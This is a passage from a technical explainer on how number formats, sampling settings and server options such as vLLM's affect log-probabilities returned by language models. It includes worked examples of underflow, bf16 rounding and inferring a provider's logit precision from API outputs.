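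A token can also seem to be missing, or to have the wrong value, because different tokens can look the same on screen. At one position in the poem, "ath" is listed twice, with logprobs of 0.000000 and −26.375. One of the two probably begins with a space that the web page doesn't show. Looking up the token by its visible text could therefore give a logprob that is wrong by about 26 nats. OpenAI returns each token's bytes, which distinguish tokens that look the same. vLLM can optionally return each token's vocabulary number instead of its text, which Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* recommends for tokens that JSON can't represent.

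### Raw and processed logprobs

Between computing the logits and picking a token, the software usually alters the distribution. It divides the logits by the temperature, a setting that makes the output more varied when it is above 1 and more predictable when it is below 1. Penalties lower the logits of tokens that the text already contains. A mask forbids certain tokens outright, for example those that would break a required format. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, and discards the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the length of the top-k list.)

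Raw logprobs describe the distribution before these changes, and processed logprobs describe it afterwards. With temperature T and no penalties, the processed logprob of a token that survives is

ln q_i = z_i / T − ln Σ_kept exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's logit and the sum covers only the tokens that the software has kept. Every other token has a probability of exactly zero, and so a logprob of minus infinity.

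The example below has four tokens, a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.8.

| Token | Logit | Raw logprob | After temperature | After temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 4 | −0.170 | −0.465 | −0.313 |
| no | 2 | −2.170 | −1.465 | −1.313 |
| maybe | 1 | −3.170 | −1.965 | −∞ |
| fish | −10 | −14.170 | −7.465 | −∞ |

After the temperature change, "yes" and "no" together have 86% of the probability, and "maybe" has 14%, up from a raw 4%. The top-p threshold is 0.8, so the filter keeps "yes" and "no" and sets "maybe" and "fish" to zero. The processed values therefore don't distinguish "maybe" from "fish", although the raw probability of "maybe" is 60,000 times that of "fish".

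Temperature alone can badly distort a comparison. The raw gap between "no" and "fish" is 12 nats, but at a temperature of 2 it is 6. Many people set the temperature close to 0 to get repeatable answers, which widens the gaps. At 0.01, the processed logprob of "no" is about 200 nats below that of "yes", compared with 2 nats in the raw values. If the temperature T is known and the list is complete, multiplying every processed logprob by T and normalising again recovers the raw values, but a value that a filter has removed cannot be recovered.

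Raw logprobs are better suited to most questions about how a prompt affects a model. Processed logprobs measure how likely the system is to output a token with its current settings. Either can be higher than the other. For example, if a mask forces an answer to begin with a curly bracket when the model would have started with "Sure", the bracket's processed probability is 1, but its raw probability may be tiny.

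### vLLM's settings

vLLM lets the operator choose between the two. According to vLLM's documentation, the setting --logprobs-mode has four options: raw_logprobs, processed_logprobs, raw_logits and processed_logits. The default is raw_logprobs. The guide to the current version, V1, lists this default among the changes from the older V0, so the same request may give different numbers in the two versions. A study that used vLLM should state the version and the mode.

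The mode is set for the whole server, so someone who rents access to a model from a company that runs vLLM gets the mode the company chose. By default, the server also loads the sampling settings that come with the model's files. These can include top-p sampling, so in the processed modes a user who never asked for it may still find tokens at minus infinity.

Another server setting, --max-logprobs, limits the list length. The default is 20, copied from OpenAI's limit. Setting it to −1 removes the limit, but the server may then run out of memory, according to vLLM's documentation. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the full output is 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes at four bytes each. Someone who needs the logprob of one token at one position can avoid this problem by generating only one token.

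vLLM picks a token by combining the probabilities with random numbers, which are in fp32 by default. These can cut off the rarest outcomes, so a token with a very low but finite logprob might never appear, however many samples the user draws. The option --use-fp64-gumbel switches to 64-bit random numbers, but this is much slower on most graphics processors.

If a provider doesn't say whether its logprobs are raw or processed, a user can find out by sending the same prompt at two temperatures. Raw values stay the same apart from noise, while processed values move closer together or further apart. Logprobs may reflect some adjustments but not others, so each adjustment needs its own test. For instance, OpenAI's logprobs have not reflected logit bias since March 2024.

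When a mask limits the output to certain answers, another way to check whether the logprobs are raw is to add up the probabilities of those answers, which would total 1 after the mask. In Dong's example, the only permitted answers are "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral", with logprobs of −4.8219, −5.6293 and −0.0214. The corresponding probabilities add up to 0.990, so if the example is real output, its values are raw.

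### Minus infinity

No finite logit can produce a logprob of minus infinity, because the exponential of a finite number is always above zero. Minus infinity in returned data usually means that a mask or a sampling filter removed the token, though rounding a tiny probability to zero before taking its logarithm has the same effect. As the "maybe" example shows, the value does not measure how unlikely the token is under the model.

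Rounding and filtering can both produce -inf, so they are easy to confuse. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user complains that logits from vLLM often "round to -inf" even though they are well within the range of the number format. Rounding doesn't turn such values into infinity, so a filter is the more likely cause. Rerunning in a raw mode would show whether the values come back.

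JSON, which most APIs use for their responses, cannot represent infinity, so some servers replace a filtered token's logprob of negative infinity with a large negative number. If that number is −9999.0, it is identical to the placeholder OpenAI uses for tokens outside its top 20. Those tokens have logprobs below the top-20 cut-off, but a token that a filter removed may have had a raw logprob well above it.

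Another user's output in *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* shows what a filtered list can look like. It has 20 entries under the heading "logprobs", although the numbers are evidently probabilities:

| Token's number in the vocabulary | Value |
|---|---|
| 236840 | 0.99982 |
| 17576 | 0.00018 |
| 329 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 16, 0, 15, 13 and 13 others | 0.0 |

The 17 zeros belong to tokens 0 to 16, the first 17 entries in the vocabulary, which are very unlikely to be the model's next choices. It is much more likely that a mask or filter had left only three tokens, and that the software filled the other places from the start of the vocabulary because everything else was tied at minus infinity. If so, the list contains three values and gives no information about any other token. The support bot told the user that the top token was always close to 1 because the model was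 very confident, but the filter may also have contributed to the 0.99982.

### A logprob of exactly zero

If those 17 zeros were logprobs, they would mean that 17 different tokens were all certain. A probability of zero means "impossible" but a logprob of zero means "certain", so mislabelling a column can make impossible tokens look certain, or the reverse, without causing an error. Logprobs are never positive, so a column that includes 0.99982 can't contain logprobs.

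If the column does contain logprobs, 0.0 usually means the probability rounds to 1. A processed logprob can also be exactly zero because a mask left only one token to choose from, and that zero gives no information about the model's own preference.

If the generated token's probability is rounded to 1, subtracting it from 1 wrongly gives zero as the chance of any other token. The other listed tokens often allow a better estimate. In the poem, the generated "ath" has a logprob of 0.000000. Rounded to six decimal places, this shows only that all other tokens together have a probability below about 5 in 10 million. The 19 listed alternatives add up to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unlisted tokens add at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, by the upper limit given earlier for this position. The chance of some token other than "ath" was therefore between about 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 70 million.

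## When does a number format turn a small probability into zero?

A probability becomes zero when it is less than about half the smallest positive number the format can hold. This is called underflow. For a single token's probability, only fp16 is likely to cause it. The limits in the table come from Blanchard and colleagues' comparison of number formats. The table adds fp64, a 64-bit format with 53 significant bits that many scientific programs use by default.

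| Format | Smallest positive number | Its logarithm | Smallest normal number | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 2⁻²⁴, or 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | −16.6 | 2⁻¹⁴, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | −9.7 |
| bf16 | 2⁻¹³³, or 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | −92.2 | 2⁻¹²⁶, or 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | −87.3 |
| fp32 | 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | −103.3 | 2⁻¹²⁶, or 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | −87.3 |
| fp64 | 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, or 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ | −744.4 | 2⁻¹⁰²², or 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | −708.4 |

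In fp16, any token with a logprob below −17.3 gets a probability of zero. This limit is 0.7 lower than the −16.6 in the table because fp16 rounds numbers just over half its smallest positive value up to that value. The second most likely headline category in OpenAI's example, at −18.75, would get a probability of zero, and so would 19 of the 20 tokens listed after "Bene" in the poem, where the second token is at −23.4. The limit in fp32 is −104, far below the lowest logprob in that list, −30.25.

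### Subnormal numbers

A floating-point number normally has a leading digit of 1, as in 1.01 × 2⁻⁵ (with the digits in binary). In fp16 the lowest exponent is −14, so this rule alone would leave no numbers between 2⁻¹⁴ and zero. Subnormal numbers fill the gap by allowing leading zeros, as in 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁴. They are evenly spaced, 2⁻²⁴ apart in fp16, so they have fewer significant digits the closer they are to zero.

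Logprobs become inaccurate before probabilities get small enough to round to zero. The four smallest positive numbers in fp16 are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times 2⁻²⁴, with logarithms of −16.64, −15.94, −15.54 and −15.25, and fp16 can't represent any value between them. A probability of 8 × 10⁻⁸ has a logprob of −16.34, but storing the probability in fp16 changes its logprob to −16.64. If the lowest logprobs in a data file repeatedly take these four values, with minus infinity below them, somebody almost certainly stored the probabilities in fp16 at some point.

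Subnormal numbers can be slow to process, so some hardware and software flushes them (replaces them with zero). The limit then rises to the smallest normal number, which is a log probability of −9.7 in fp16 and −87.3 in fp32. The median cut-off of the poem's top-20 lists is −9.9, so with flushing in fp16, at least one listed token's probability would become zero at about half the positions.

Flushing depends on the chip and on compiler settings that few users of a language model ever see:

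- Intel's current C++ compiler flushes subnormal results at every optimisation level except the lowest, according to Intel's *ftz, Qftz* (2026).
- The compiler for NVIDIA graphics processors flushes them if the programmer sets the option -ftz=true. A reply in the forum thread *Default flush to zero mode on Fermi?* quotes a programming guide that gives -ftz=false as the default for newer chips, but the user who started the thread had found flushing instructions in a program compiled without setting the option.
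- On AMD's MI200 processors, the fp16 and bf16 matrix instructions flush subnormal inputs and outputs, while the fp32 and fp64 ones don't, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. Those instructions multiply matrices and don't compute the softmax, so they may shift a logit slightly but can't directly turn a token's probability into zero.
- Intel's specification for bf16 has no subnormal numbers at all, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, so the limit there is −87.3 instead of −92.2.

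Multiplying 2⁻¹²⁶ by one half in fp32 is a quick test of whether a machine keeps subnormal numbers. The result is 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹ if it does and 0 if it flushes them.

### bf16 has plenty of range

bf16 can hold numbers as small as about 10⁻⁴⁰, but it is often wrongly blamed for vanishing probabilities, perhaps because it has 16 bits like fp16. Its weakness is low precision. Wu and Xu (2026) note in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* that its rounding errors are about eight times larger than those of fp16 for values that both formats can hold.

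Suppose a token's logprob is about −20, and a program can save either the probability or the logprob. The table shows how far off the logprob could be when someone reads the file back, assuming all other arithmetic is exact.

| Format | Error if the file holds the probability | Error if the file holds the logprob |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | infinite | 0.008 |
| bf16 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| fp32 | 0.00000006 | 0.000001 |

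The usual advice to save logprobs is essential in fp16, but in bf16 the probability is actually the more accurate choice. Rounding to bf16 changes a normal number by at most 0.4%, whatever its size, and a 0.4% change in a probability is only 0.004 nats. A 0.4% change in −20 is 0.08. (In practice the logits themselves are often in bf16, which limits the accuracy of the logprob before anybody saves anything.)

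Underflow in fp16 is also a familiar problem in training. A gradient determines how much a training step changes one of the model's parameters. According to Debian's *amp.rst*, a page of PyTorch documentation, small gradients become zero in fp16, so the corresponding updates are lost. The standard remedy is to multiply the quantity that training minimises by a large factor, which makes every gradient larger, and then divide the gradients by the same factor before updating the parameters.

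A scale factor is less useful for token probabilities because they cover too wide a range. The largest number in fp16 is 65,504, about 10¹² times the smallest positive one, a range of 27.7 nats. The 20 probabilities in the list after "Bene" span more than 30 nats, so no single factor would fit them all into fp16, but their logarithms fit easily.

### The same token computed in two ways

In the earlier example with "yes", "no" and "fish", raising the logit of "yes" to 10 puts "fish" 20 nats below it. One way to get the logprobs is to compute the softmax, store the probabilities and take their logarithms. The other is to compute the log-softmax directly, by subtracting the largest logit from every logit, summing the exponentials of the shifted logits, and subtracting the logarithm of that sum from each shifted logit.

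| Step | yes | no | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 10 | 2 | −10 |
| Subtract the largest logit | 0 | −8 | −20 |
| Exponentiate | 1 | 0.000335 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Divide by the sum, 1.000335, and store in fp16 | 0.9995 | 0.000335 | 0 |
| Take the logarithm of the stored probability | −0.0005 | −8.00 | −∞ |
| Log-softmax: subtract ln 1.000335 from the second row | −0.0003 | −8.0003 | −20.0003 |

Both methods start from the same three logits and use the same exponentials, but the log-softmax never takes the logarithm of the tiny exponential for "fish". That exponential only adds two billionths to a sum of about 1, so the result barely changes if the exponential underflows to zero. The logprob itself comes from −20, which any of the formats can hold.

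PyTorch's code works this way. A comment in Debian's copy of the source file *softmax.cpp* lists five loops, which find the largest logit, exponentiate the differences from it, add the results, take the logarithm of the sum and subtract. In the GPU version, the last step is "input - max_input - logsum", usually in fp32 even when the logits arrive in a 16-bit format. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.nn.functional.log_softmax* warns that doing the softmax and the logarithm separately is slower and numerically unstable.

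In *Justification for LogSoftmax being better than Log(Softmax)*, Zhihan, a PyTorch forum user, was puzzled by this warning because the ordinary softmax also subtracts the largest logit and is stable. The subtraction prevents overflow, where an exponential is too large for the format, and guarantees that the sum is at least 1, but it doesn't make small probabilities any larger. The softmax is stable in the sense that returning 0 instead of 2 × 10⁻⁹ gives an absolute error of only 2 × 10⁻⁹. Taking the logarithm makes the error infinite, because the logarithm of 0 is negative infinity.

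Leaving out the subtraction is worse still, because the exponentials can overflow. Blanchard and colleagues tested both versions on 2,500 sets of ten logits from a network that recognises handwritten digits, with values between about −19 and 20. In fp16, where exponentials overflow above about 11, the version without the subtraction returned infinity for 475 of the sets, while the version with it never overflowed. Without the subtraction, the exponentials can also underflow. If every logit is below about −104, they are all zero in fp32 and the logarithm of their sum is minus infinity, although the probabilities may be ordinary.

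Even the log-softmax needs an accurate sum. Suppose 100,000 tokens are each 9.2 nats less likely than the top token. Their exponentials are each about 0.0001 and the top token's is 1, so the sum should be about 11. But the next number after 1 in fp16 is about 1.001, so 1 + 0.0001 rounds to 1. A program that starts from 1 and adds the rest one at a time in fp16 finishes with a sum of 1, and every logprob comes out 2.4 nats too high. Blanchard and colleagues' worst-case error bound for such sums in fp16 stops being informative at around 2,000 terms, far fewer than the number of tokens in a real vocabulary. Adding in fp32 avoids the problem, even if the logits themselves are in fp16.

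With fp32 throughout, taking the logarithm of the softmax usually works because few tokens are more than 104 nats below the top one. But a low temperature widens the gaps. At a temperature of 0.1 they are ten times wider, so a token 12 nats below the top one ends up 120 nats below it and gets a probability of zero. vLLM computes its logprobs with the log-softmax in fp32, so underflow can't have caused the minus infinities described earlier.

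### Drawing rare tokens has a higher limit

Fp32 random numbers can keep JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, from ever drawing a rare token, as they can in vLLM. JAX picks a token by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and choosing the largest total. This selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires, provided that the random numbers can be large enough. In fp32 the largest is about 16, according to JAX's page on these numbers. A true Gumbel number would exceed 16 with probability of about e⁻¹⁶, or one in nine million.

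For this reason, the documentation of JAX's sampling function warns that draws are biased for probabilities below about 10⁻⁷. A "high" mode raises the largest random number to about 32 and lowers the limit to about 10⁻¹⁴, with roughly twice the computation. In the default mode, a token 20 nats below the top one should appear about twice in a billion draws, but it can be drawn only if the top token gets a random number below about −4, which is extremely rare. Someone who drew ten billion tokens to check the logprob might well see none and wrongly conclude that the logprob was too high.

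### Probabilities close to 1

Floating-point formats have far more numbers near 0 than near 1. fp32 can hold numbers as small as about 10⁻⁴⁵, but the largest number it can hold below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, a gap of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The gap is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in fp64, 0.0005 in fp16 and 0.004 in bf16.

So subtracting the top token's probability from 1 is unreliable, as the "ath" example showed. If the other tokens' probabilities total 10⁻⁸, the top token's probability rounds to 1 in fp32 and the subtraction gives 0. If they total 10⁻⁷, the subtraction gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 19% too high. The small probabilities are still accurate to about seven digits, so adding them up gives an accurate total.

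Suppose a change to the prompt raises the total probability of all tokens other than the top one from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. The top token's logprob falls by only a millionth, but the other tokens become a thousand times more likely, which is a log-ratio of 6.9. In fp32, subtracting the top token's probability from 1 gives 0 for the original prompt, so the computed log-ratio would be infinite.

Logarithms alone don't solve this. fp32 can store a logprob of −10⁻¹⁰, but the log-softmax must first compute ln(1 + z), where 1 is the top token's exponential after the subtraction and z is the sum of the other tokens' exponentials. When z is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, 1 + z rounds to 1 and the logarithm is exactly 0. Blanchard and colleagues recommend passing z alone to log1p, a standard function that computes ln(1 + z) accurately. PyTorch's formula includes the 1 in the sum and takes an ordinary logarithm. The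 alternatives to "ath" total less than 6 × 10⁻⁸, so in fp32 PyTorch's formula would return a logprob of exactly 0 for that token.

Someone with all the logits can avoid the problem by using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds of token i = z_i − ln Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j)

The sum covers every token except i, so the calculation never uses a probability close to 1. In the example above, the log-odds of "yes" are 10 − ln(e² + e⁻¹⁰), or 8.00. If a top token's probability rises from 1 − 10⁻⁹ to 1 − 10⁻¹², fp32 rounds both values to 1, but the log-odds rise from 20.7 to 27.6.

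### Products of many probabilities

A text's probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities, can underflow even when every token is quite likely. If each of 200 tokens has a logprob of −0.6 (a probability of 0.549), the product is e⁻¹²⁰, about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which rounds to zero in fp32.

A program that multiplies the probabilities one at a time may not return zero, though. On hardware that flushes subnormal numbers, the running product becomes zero at the 146th token. On hardware that keeps them, the product shrinks to the smallest positive number the format can represent, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and stays there because 0.549 times that number rounds back up to it. The logarithm of the result is then −103.3, which looks like a real measurement but would be the same for 200 tokens or 2,000.

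Switching to fp64 only postpones the problem to about 1,240 tokens. Adding the logprobs instead gives −120, and in fp32 the accumulated rounding error over 200 additions is less than 0.001. The running total should not be in bf16, because it would get stuck at −256. The next bf16 number down is −258, so −256.6 rounds back to −256.

Sometimes an analysis needs a sum of such probabilities, for instance when a model could phrase the same answer in three ways. If the phrasings have logprobs of −120, −121 and −125, exponentiating them in fp32 gives three zeros. The log-sum-exp, the same calculation that supplies the normalising term in the log-softmax, works here too. Subtract the largest, −120, exponentiate, add, take the logarithm and put the −120 back:

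−120 + ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵) = −119.68

Dividing the result by ln 10, or 2.303, gives the base-10 exponent, −52.0. The program can then print the probability as a power of ten without having to store the number 10⁻⁵² itself.

### Where the error enters ordinary code

In the table, x is a set of logits, p a probability and lp a logprob. The functions have the same or similar names in most numerical libraries.

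| Code | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| log(softmax(x)) | Small probabilities are zero before the logarithm | log_softmax(x) |
| log_softmax(x) with 16-bit logits | The result is also in 16 bits | log_softmax(x, dtype=torch.float32) |
| Saving exp(lp) in fp16, or with a few decimals | Zeros in the data file | Save lp in fp32 |
| log(p1 / p0) | Infinite or undefined if p0 is zero | lp1 − lp0 |
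| 1 − exp(lp) for the top token | Zero near certainty | −expm1(lp), or add up the other tokens |
| prod(p) over a text | Zero, or a value that has stopped shrinking | sum(lp) |
| log(sum(exp(lp))) | Minus infinity for very unlikely texts | logsumexp(lp) |
| log(mean(p)) over n prompts | Prompts with an underflowed p count as zero | logsumexp(lp) − log(n) |
| log(p + 1e-10) | Every tiny probability gets about −23 | log_softmax(x), with no added constant |

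The function expm1 computes eˣ − 1 accurately when x is close to 0. It helps only if the logprob is accurate, so it can't recover the other tokens' total probability from a top logprob that was rounded to exactly 0.

The dtype setting in the second row makes PyTorch convert the logits to fp32 first, so the result isn't rounded to 16 bits again. It can't restore digits the logits had already lost.

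The added constant in the last row is probably the most harmful of these habits, because the code appears to work. Tokens at 10⁻¹² and 10⁻³⁰ both come out at about −23.0, so their log-ratio is nearly 0 instead of 41. In fp16 the constant doesn't even prevent minus infinity, since 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to zero in that format. A related safeguard clamps every probability between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, but in fp32 the upper limit rounds to 1 and has no effect.

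The direct softmax is the better choice in one case, when the goal is the probability and not its logarithm. Blanchard and colleagues then recommend dividing by the sum of the exponentials, because exponentiating a logprob magnifies its rounding error. They tested this in fp16, where the difference is noticeable. In fp32, a logprob of −20 gives a probability that is off by around one part in a million, which very rarely matters.

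None of the repairs can recover a probability already stored as zero. If the logits are gone and only fp16 probabilities remain, a zero is a censored value, meaning that only an upper bound on the logprob is known. That bound is −17.3, or −9.7 if the hardware flushed subnormal numbers to zero.

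## How coarse are log-probabilities computed from bf16 logits?

bf16 has enough range to keep small probabilities from becoming zero, but its numbers are far apart. Log-probabilities computed from bf16 logits therefore move in steps, usually of between 0.06 and 0.25 nats. With 8 significant bits, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced numbers between one power of two and the next. For a logit between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, the grid spacing is

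2ᵉ / 128 = 2ᵉ⁻⁷

Doubling a logit, positive or negative, doubles the step. Rounding moves a logit by at most half a step. The last three columns of the table give the largest possible error, in nats, in a quantity that depends on one, two or four rounded logits.

| Size of logit | Step | Effect of one step on a small probability | One logit | Two logits | Four logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 | 6% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.125 |
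| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 13% | 0.06 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 8 | 3,000-fold | 4 | 8 | 16 |

For bf16 logits of 16 to 32, rounding alone can change a token's probability by about 6%. Representable values are eight times closer together in fp16 and 65,536 times closer together in fp32.

### What rounding does to a log-ratio

The difference between two tokens' logprobs under the same prompt depends on two rounded logits, because both logprobs subtract the log of the same normalising sum, which cancels. A log-ratio compares logprobs from two different prompts, so the sums differ and don't cancel. If the model is almost certain of its top token, the log of the sum is practically that token's logit, including its rounding error. The rare token's logprob is then the difference between two rounded logits, and the log-ratio depends on four.

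In this example, the second prompt has almost no effect on the rare token.

| | Top logit | Rare logit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, exact | 24.062 | 17.563 | 6.499 |
| Prompt 1, bf16 | 24.000 | 17.625 | 6.375 |
| Prompt 2, exact | 24.063 | 17.562 | 6.501 |
| Prompt 2, bf16 | 24.125 | 17.500 | 6.625 |

The true log-ratio is −0.002, but the bf16 logits give −0.25, so the token appears to have become 22% less likely. This is the worst case for logits of this size. When the probability is spread over many tokens, the rounding errors in their logits largely cancel in the sum. The error in the log-ratio is then little more than the rounding error in the token's own two logits, which is at most about 0.125.

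Typical errors are smaller than the worst case. If rounding errors are spread evenly over half a step in each direction, their standard deviation is the step divided by √12, or 0.036 for a step of 0.125. A log-ratio that sums four independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.072. Averaging log-ratios over 100 different pairs of prompts reduces this to 0.007, small enough to detect a 10% change in probability (0.095 nats). Repeating one prompt doesn't help if it returns the same logits, because the rounding error is also the same.

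Coarse steps also give different prompts identical probabilities. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Llama-3 70b*, a user asked the model yes-or-no questions about 100 sentences and converted the logprobs of "yes" and "no" into probabilities. Groups of about ten sentences had exactly the same probabilities, such as 0.5621765008857981. The user checked that the prompts were different and couldn't explain the matches.

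Nobody in the thread established the cause, but the number suggests that the logits were rounded to a grid. It equals 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·²⁵) to all 16 digits, which is the probability of "yes" when its logit is exactly 0.25 above that of "no" and the two probabilities add up to 1. If the logits move in steps of 0.125, only 35 different probabilities are possible between 10% and 90%, so a hundred sentences are bound to share some. The user saw no such clusters with a compressed version of the model, which may have run in fp16.

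### Why the digits look finer than they are

Returned logprobs have six or more decimals even when the logits were on a coarse grid. In *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, a list from GPT-4o-mini contains −0.00016623331, −9.000166, −11.000166, −11.250166 and −12.250166. The user who posted the list noticed the repeated 0166 ending and accused OpenAI of tampering with the values.

An ordinary log-softmax produces the same pattern because it subtracts the logarithm of the normalising sum from every logit, and this constant is in fp32 and not on the bf16 grid. Each logprob therefore has the constant's extra digits, which are correct for the constant but add no information about the logit. When the model is nearly certain of one token, the constant rounds to that token's logit, which is on the grid, and the extra digits disappear. This is why the alternatives to "ath" in the poem have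 logprobs such as −23.375000 and −23.500000.

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) shows how to undo the shift. In its five-token example, adding the constant 3.137399435043335 to each logprob gives the logit.

| Token | Logprob | Logprob plus constant | Nearest bf16 number |
|---|---|---|---|
| line break | −1.012399435043335 | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| " I" | −2.371774435043335 | 0.765625 | 0.765625 |
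| space | −2.828805685043335 | 0.30859375 | 0.30859375 |
| " You" | −3.793649435043335 | −0.65625 | −0.65625 |
| " It" | −4.059274673461914 | −0.921875238 | −0.921875 |

The last sum is 0.0000002 off the grid. fp32 numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.0000005 apart, so the original subtraction rounded its result. A test for exact bf16 numbers would wrongly reject this list, so Zhang and colleagues accept any sum within 0.00001 of the grid.

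These logits are small, so their steps are only 0.002 to 0.016. A list from a bf16 model doesn't always show the 0.125 steps seen in the poem.

### Finding the grid from outside

An outside user has to search for the constant. Trying all 4.3 billion fp32 values would take hours for each list, but Zhang and colleagues found a shortcut that takes milliseconds. If the logits are in bf16, the first one has at most 65,536 possible values. Subtracting the first logprob from each of these values gives the candidate constants. The program adds each candidate to the remaining logprobs and discards it as soon as one sum is off the bf16 grid. If any candidate puts all 20 tokens on the grid, the list is consistent with bf16 logits.

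The program tries two 8-bit formats first, then bf16 and fp16, and reports fp32 if none of them fits. The order matters because numbers on a coarse grid usually fit a finer one as well.

To validate the method, Zhang and colleagues took fp32 logits from GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, rounded them to each format and tested lists from 100 prompts. The main errors were between the two 8-bit formats, with 11% of the E4M3 lists misidentified as the coarser E5M2. In one of them, the true logits were 1.625, 0.625, 0.625, −0.75 and −1. Adding 1.375 to all five gives 3, 2, 2, 0.625 and 0.375, which fit E5M2. Both sets of logits produce the same logprobs, so that list isn't enough to identify the format, though adding more lists usually is.

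They then sent 100 simple prompts to each of ten commercial models and requested 20 logprobs per prompt.

| Format detected | Share of prompts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 100% | Both Gemini 2.0 models (Flash and Flash-Lite), GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo |
| bf16 | 100% | GPT-4.1, its mini version and GPT-4o-mini |
| bf16 | 98% | GPT-4.1-nano |
| bf16 | 97% | GPT-4o |

These are all older models, so the results may not hold for GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The bf16 results are convincing because 20 unrelated numbers would almost never fit the grid by chance, and the forum lists independently show the same pattern.

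The few exceptions are less clear. The program classed 3% of the GPT-4o lists as 8-bit and 2% of the GPT-4.1-nano lists as fp16. Zhang and colleagues attribute both to chance fits among very large logits, where the grids are coarse. That could explain the 8-bit results, but the program tests for bf16 before fp16, so the lists it classed as fp16 must have failed the bf16 test, which a chance fit wouldn't cause.

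An fp32 result is weaker evidence, because it means only that no coarser format fitted. If a provider uses fp32 to divide bf16 logits by a temperature or apply a penalty, the logits no longer fit the bf16 grid, and the program reports fp32 even though the original rounding error remains. Adding random noise to the logprobs has the same effect. The results for GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 are therefore consistent with fp32 logits but don't prove that the models used them. The method also can't distinguish fp16 from TF32, an NVIDIA format with the same number of significant bits, and it doesn't reveal the precision of the weights or earlier layers.

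### When all the logits are large

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the exact probabilities, but it can make probabilities computed from bf16 logits very inaccurate. Pythia-70M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, is an extreme case. Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026) found in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* that its median logit is 1,061, while the logits of its top two tokens typically differ by only 0.73.

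The paper gives the bf16 step "near 1000" as 8, but the step is 4 between 512 and 1,024 and becomes 8 only above 1,024. The figure of 8 is still right for the tokens that matter most, because the median is above 1,024 and the likeliest tokens have even higher logits.

With steps of 8, every logit between 1,060 and 1,068 rounds to 1,064. The ranking of the model's best candidates is lost when they round to the same value, which can happen even if their probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. Rounding can also put two almost equally likely tokens 8 nats apart if their logits fall on either side of 1,068.

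Salishev and colleagues measured how much bf16 raises the loss on about 253,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The loss, which is the average negative logprob of the correct next token, rose from 4.55 nats in fp32 to 6.68 in bf16. The typical probability of the correct token fell from 1 in 95 to 1 in 800. With bf16 weights but fp32 arithmetic, the loss was 4.56, so storing the weights in bf16 had almost no effect. The output layer, the final matrix multiplication that produces the logits, caused 1.7 nats of the 2.1-nat increase. Attention, the part of the model that combines information from different positions in the text, caused the other 0.4.

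The softmax can't undo rounding that has already happened in the logits. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two logits, 0 and 1, whose probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. Subtracting 1,025 from both gives −1,025 and −1,024, but bf16 rounds both to −1,024, so each probability becomes 0.5. Softmax programs normally subtract the largest logit before exponentiating, but that doesn't help here because the rounded logits are already equal.

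What matters is the average logit relative to the spread of the logits around it:

r = |mean of the logits| / standard deviation of the logits

The rounding steps are small compared with the differences between tokens' logits when r is small, but when r is large, the shared offset determines the step size, and a step may be larger than those differences. During training runs, Chen and colleagues recomputed the logits in fp32 from the same internal vectors and compared them with the bf16 logits. The rounding error relative to the spread increased with r.

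The offset can grow during training because Adam, the usual method for updating a model's weights, lets the average logit drift. In the most extreme test, which used models of 28 million parameters and a very high learning rate, all five runs in each of two bf16 settings eventually broke down, while none of the five runs with an fp32 output layer did. Chen and colleagues chose high learning rates to provoke the problem and warn that the results may not fully carry over to ordinary training of larger models.

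One remedy they tested is to subtract the average row of the output matrix from every row. In exact arithmetic this changes no probability, but it makes the average logit zero. Someone running Pythia-70M could probably do this once in fp32, before converting the model to bf16, and avoid most of the error from the output layer, though not the 0.4 nats from attention.

### An fp32 output layer leaves earlier errors in place

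A provider can compute the output layer in fp32, which removes the final rounding step, but the vector going into that layer still contains rounding errors from every earlier layer. The resulting logprobs no longer fall on a visible grid, so they may look more accurate than they are.

*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes how two programs can compute the same model differently. Suppose one operation gives 1.003 and the next subtracts 1. A program that stores the intermediate result in bf16 rounds 1.003 to 1 and gets 0. A program that combines the operations and keeps the intermediate result in fp32 gets about 0.003. Both programs return a bf16 number, and a large model has many places where this can happen.

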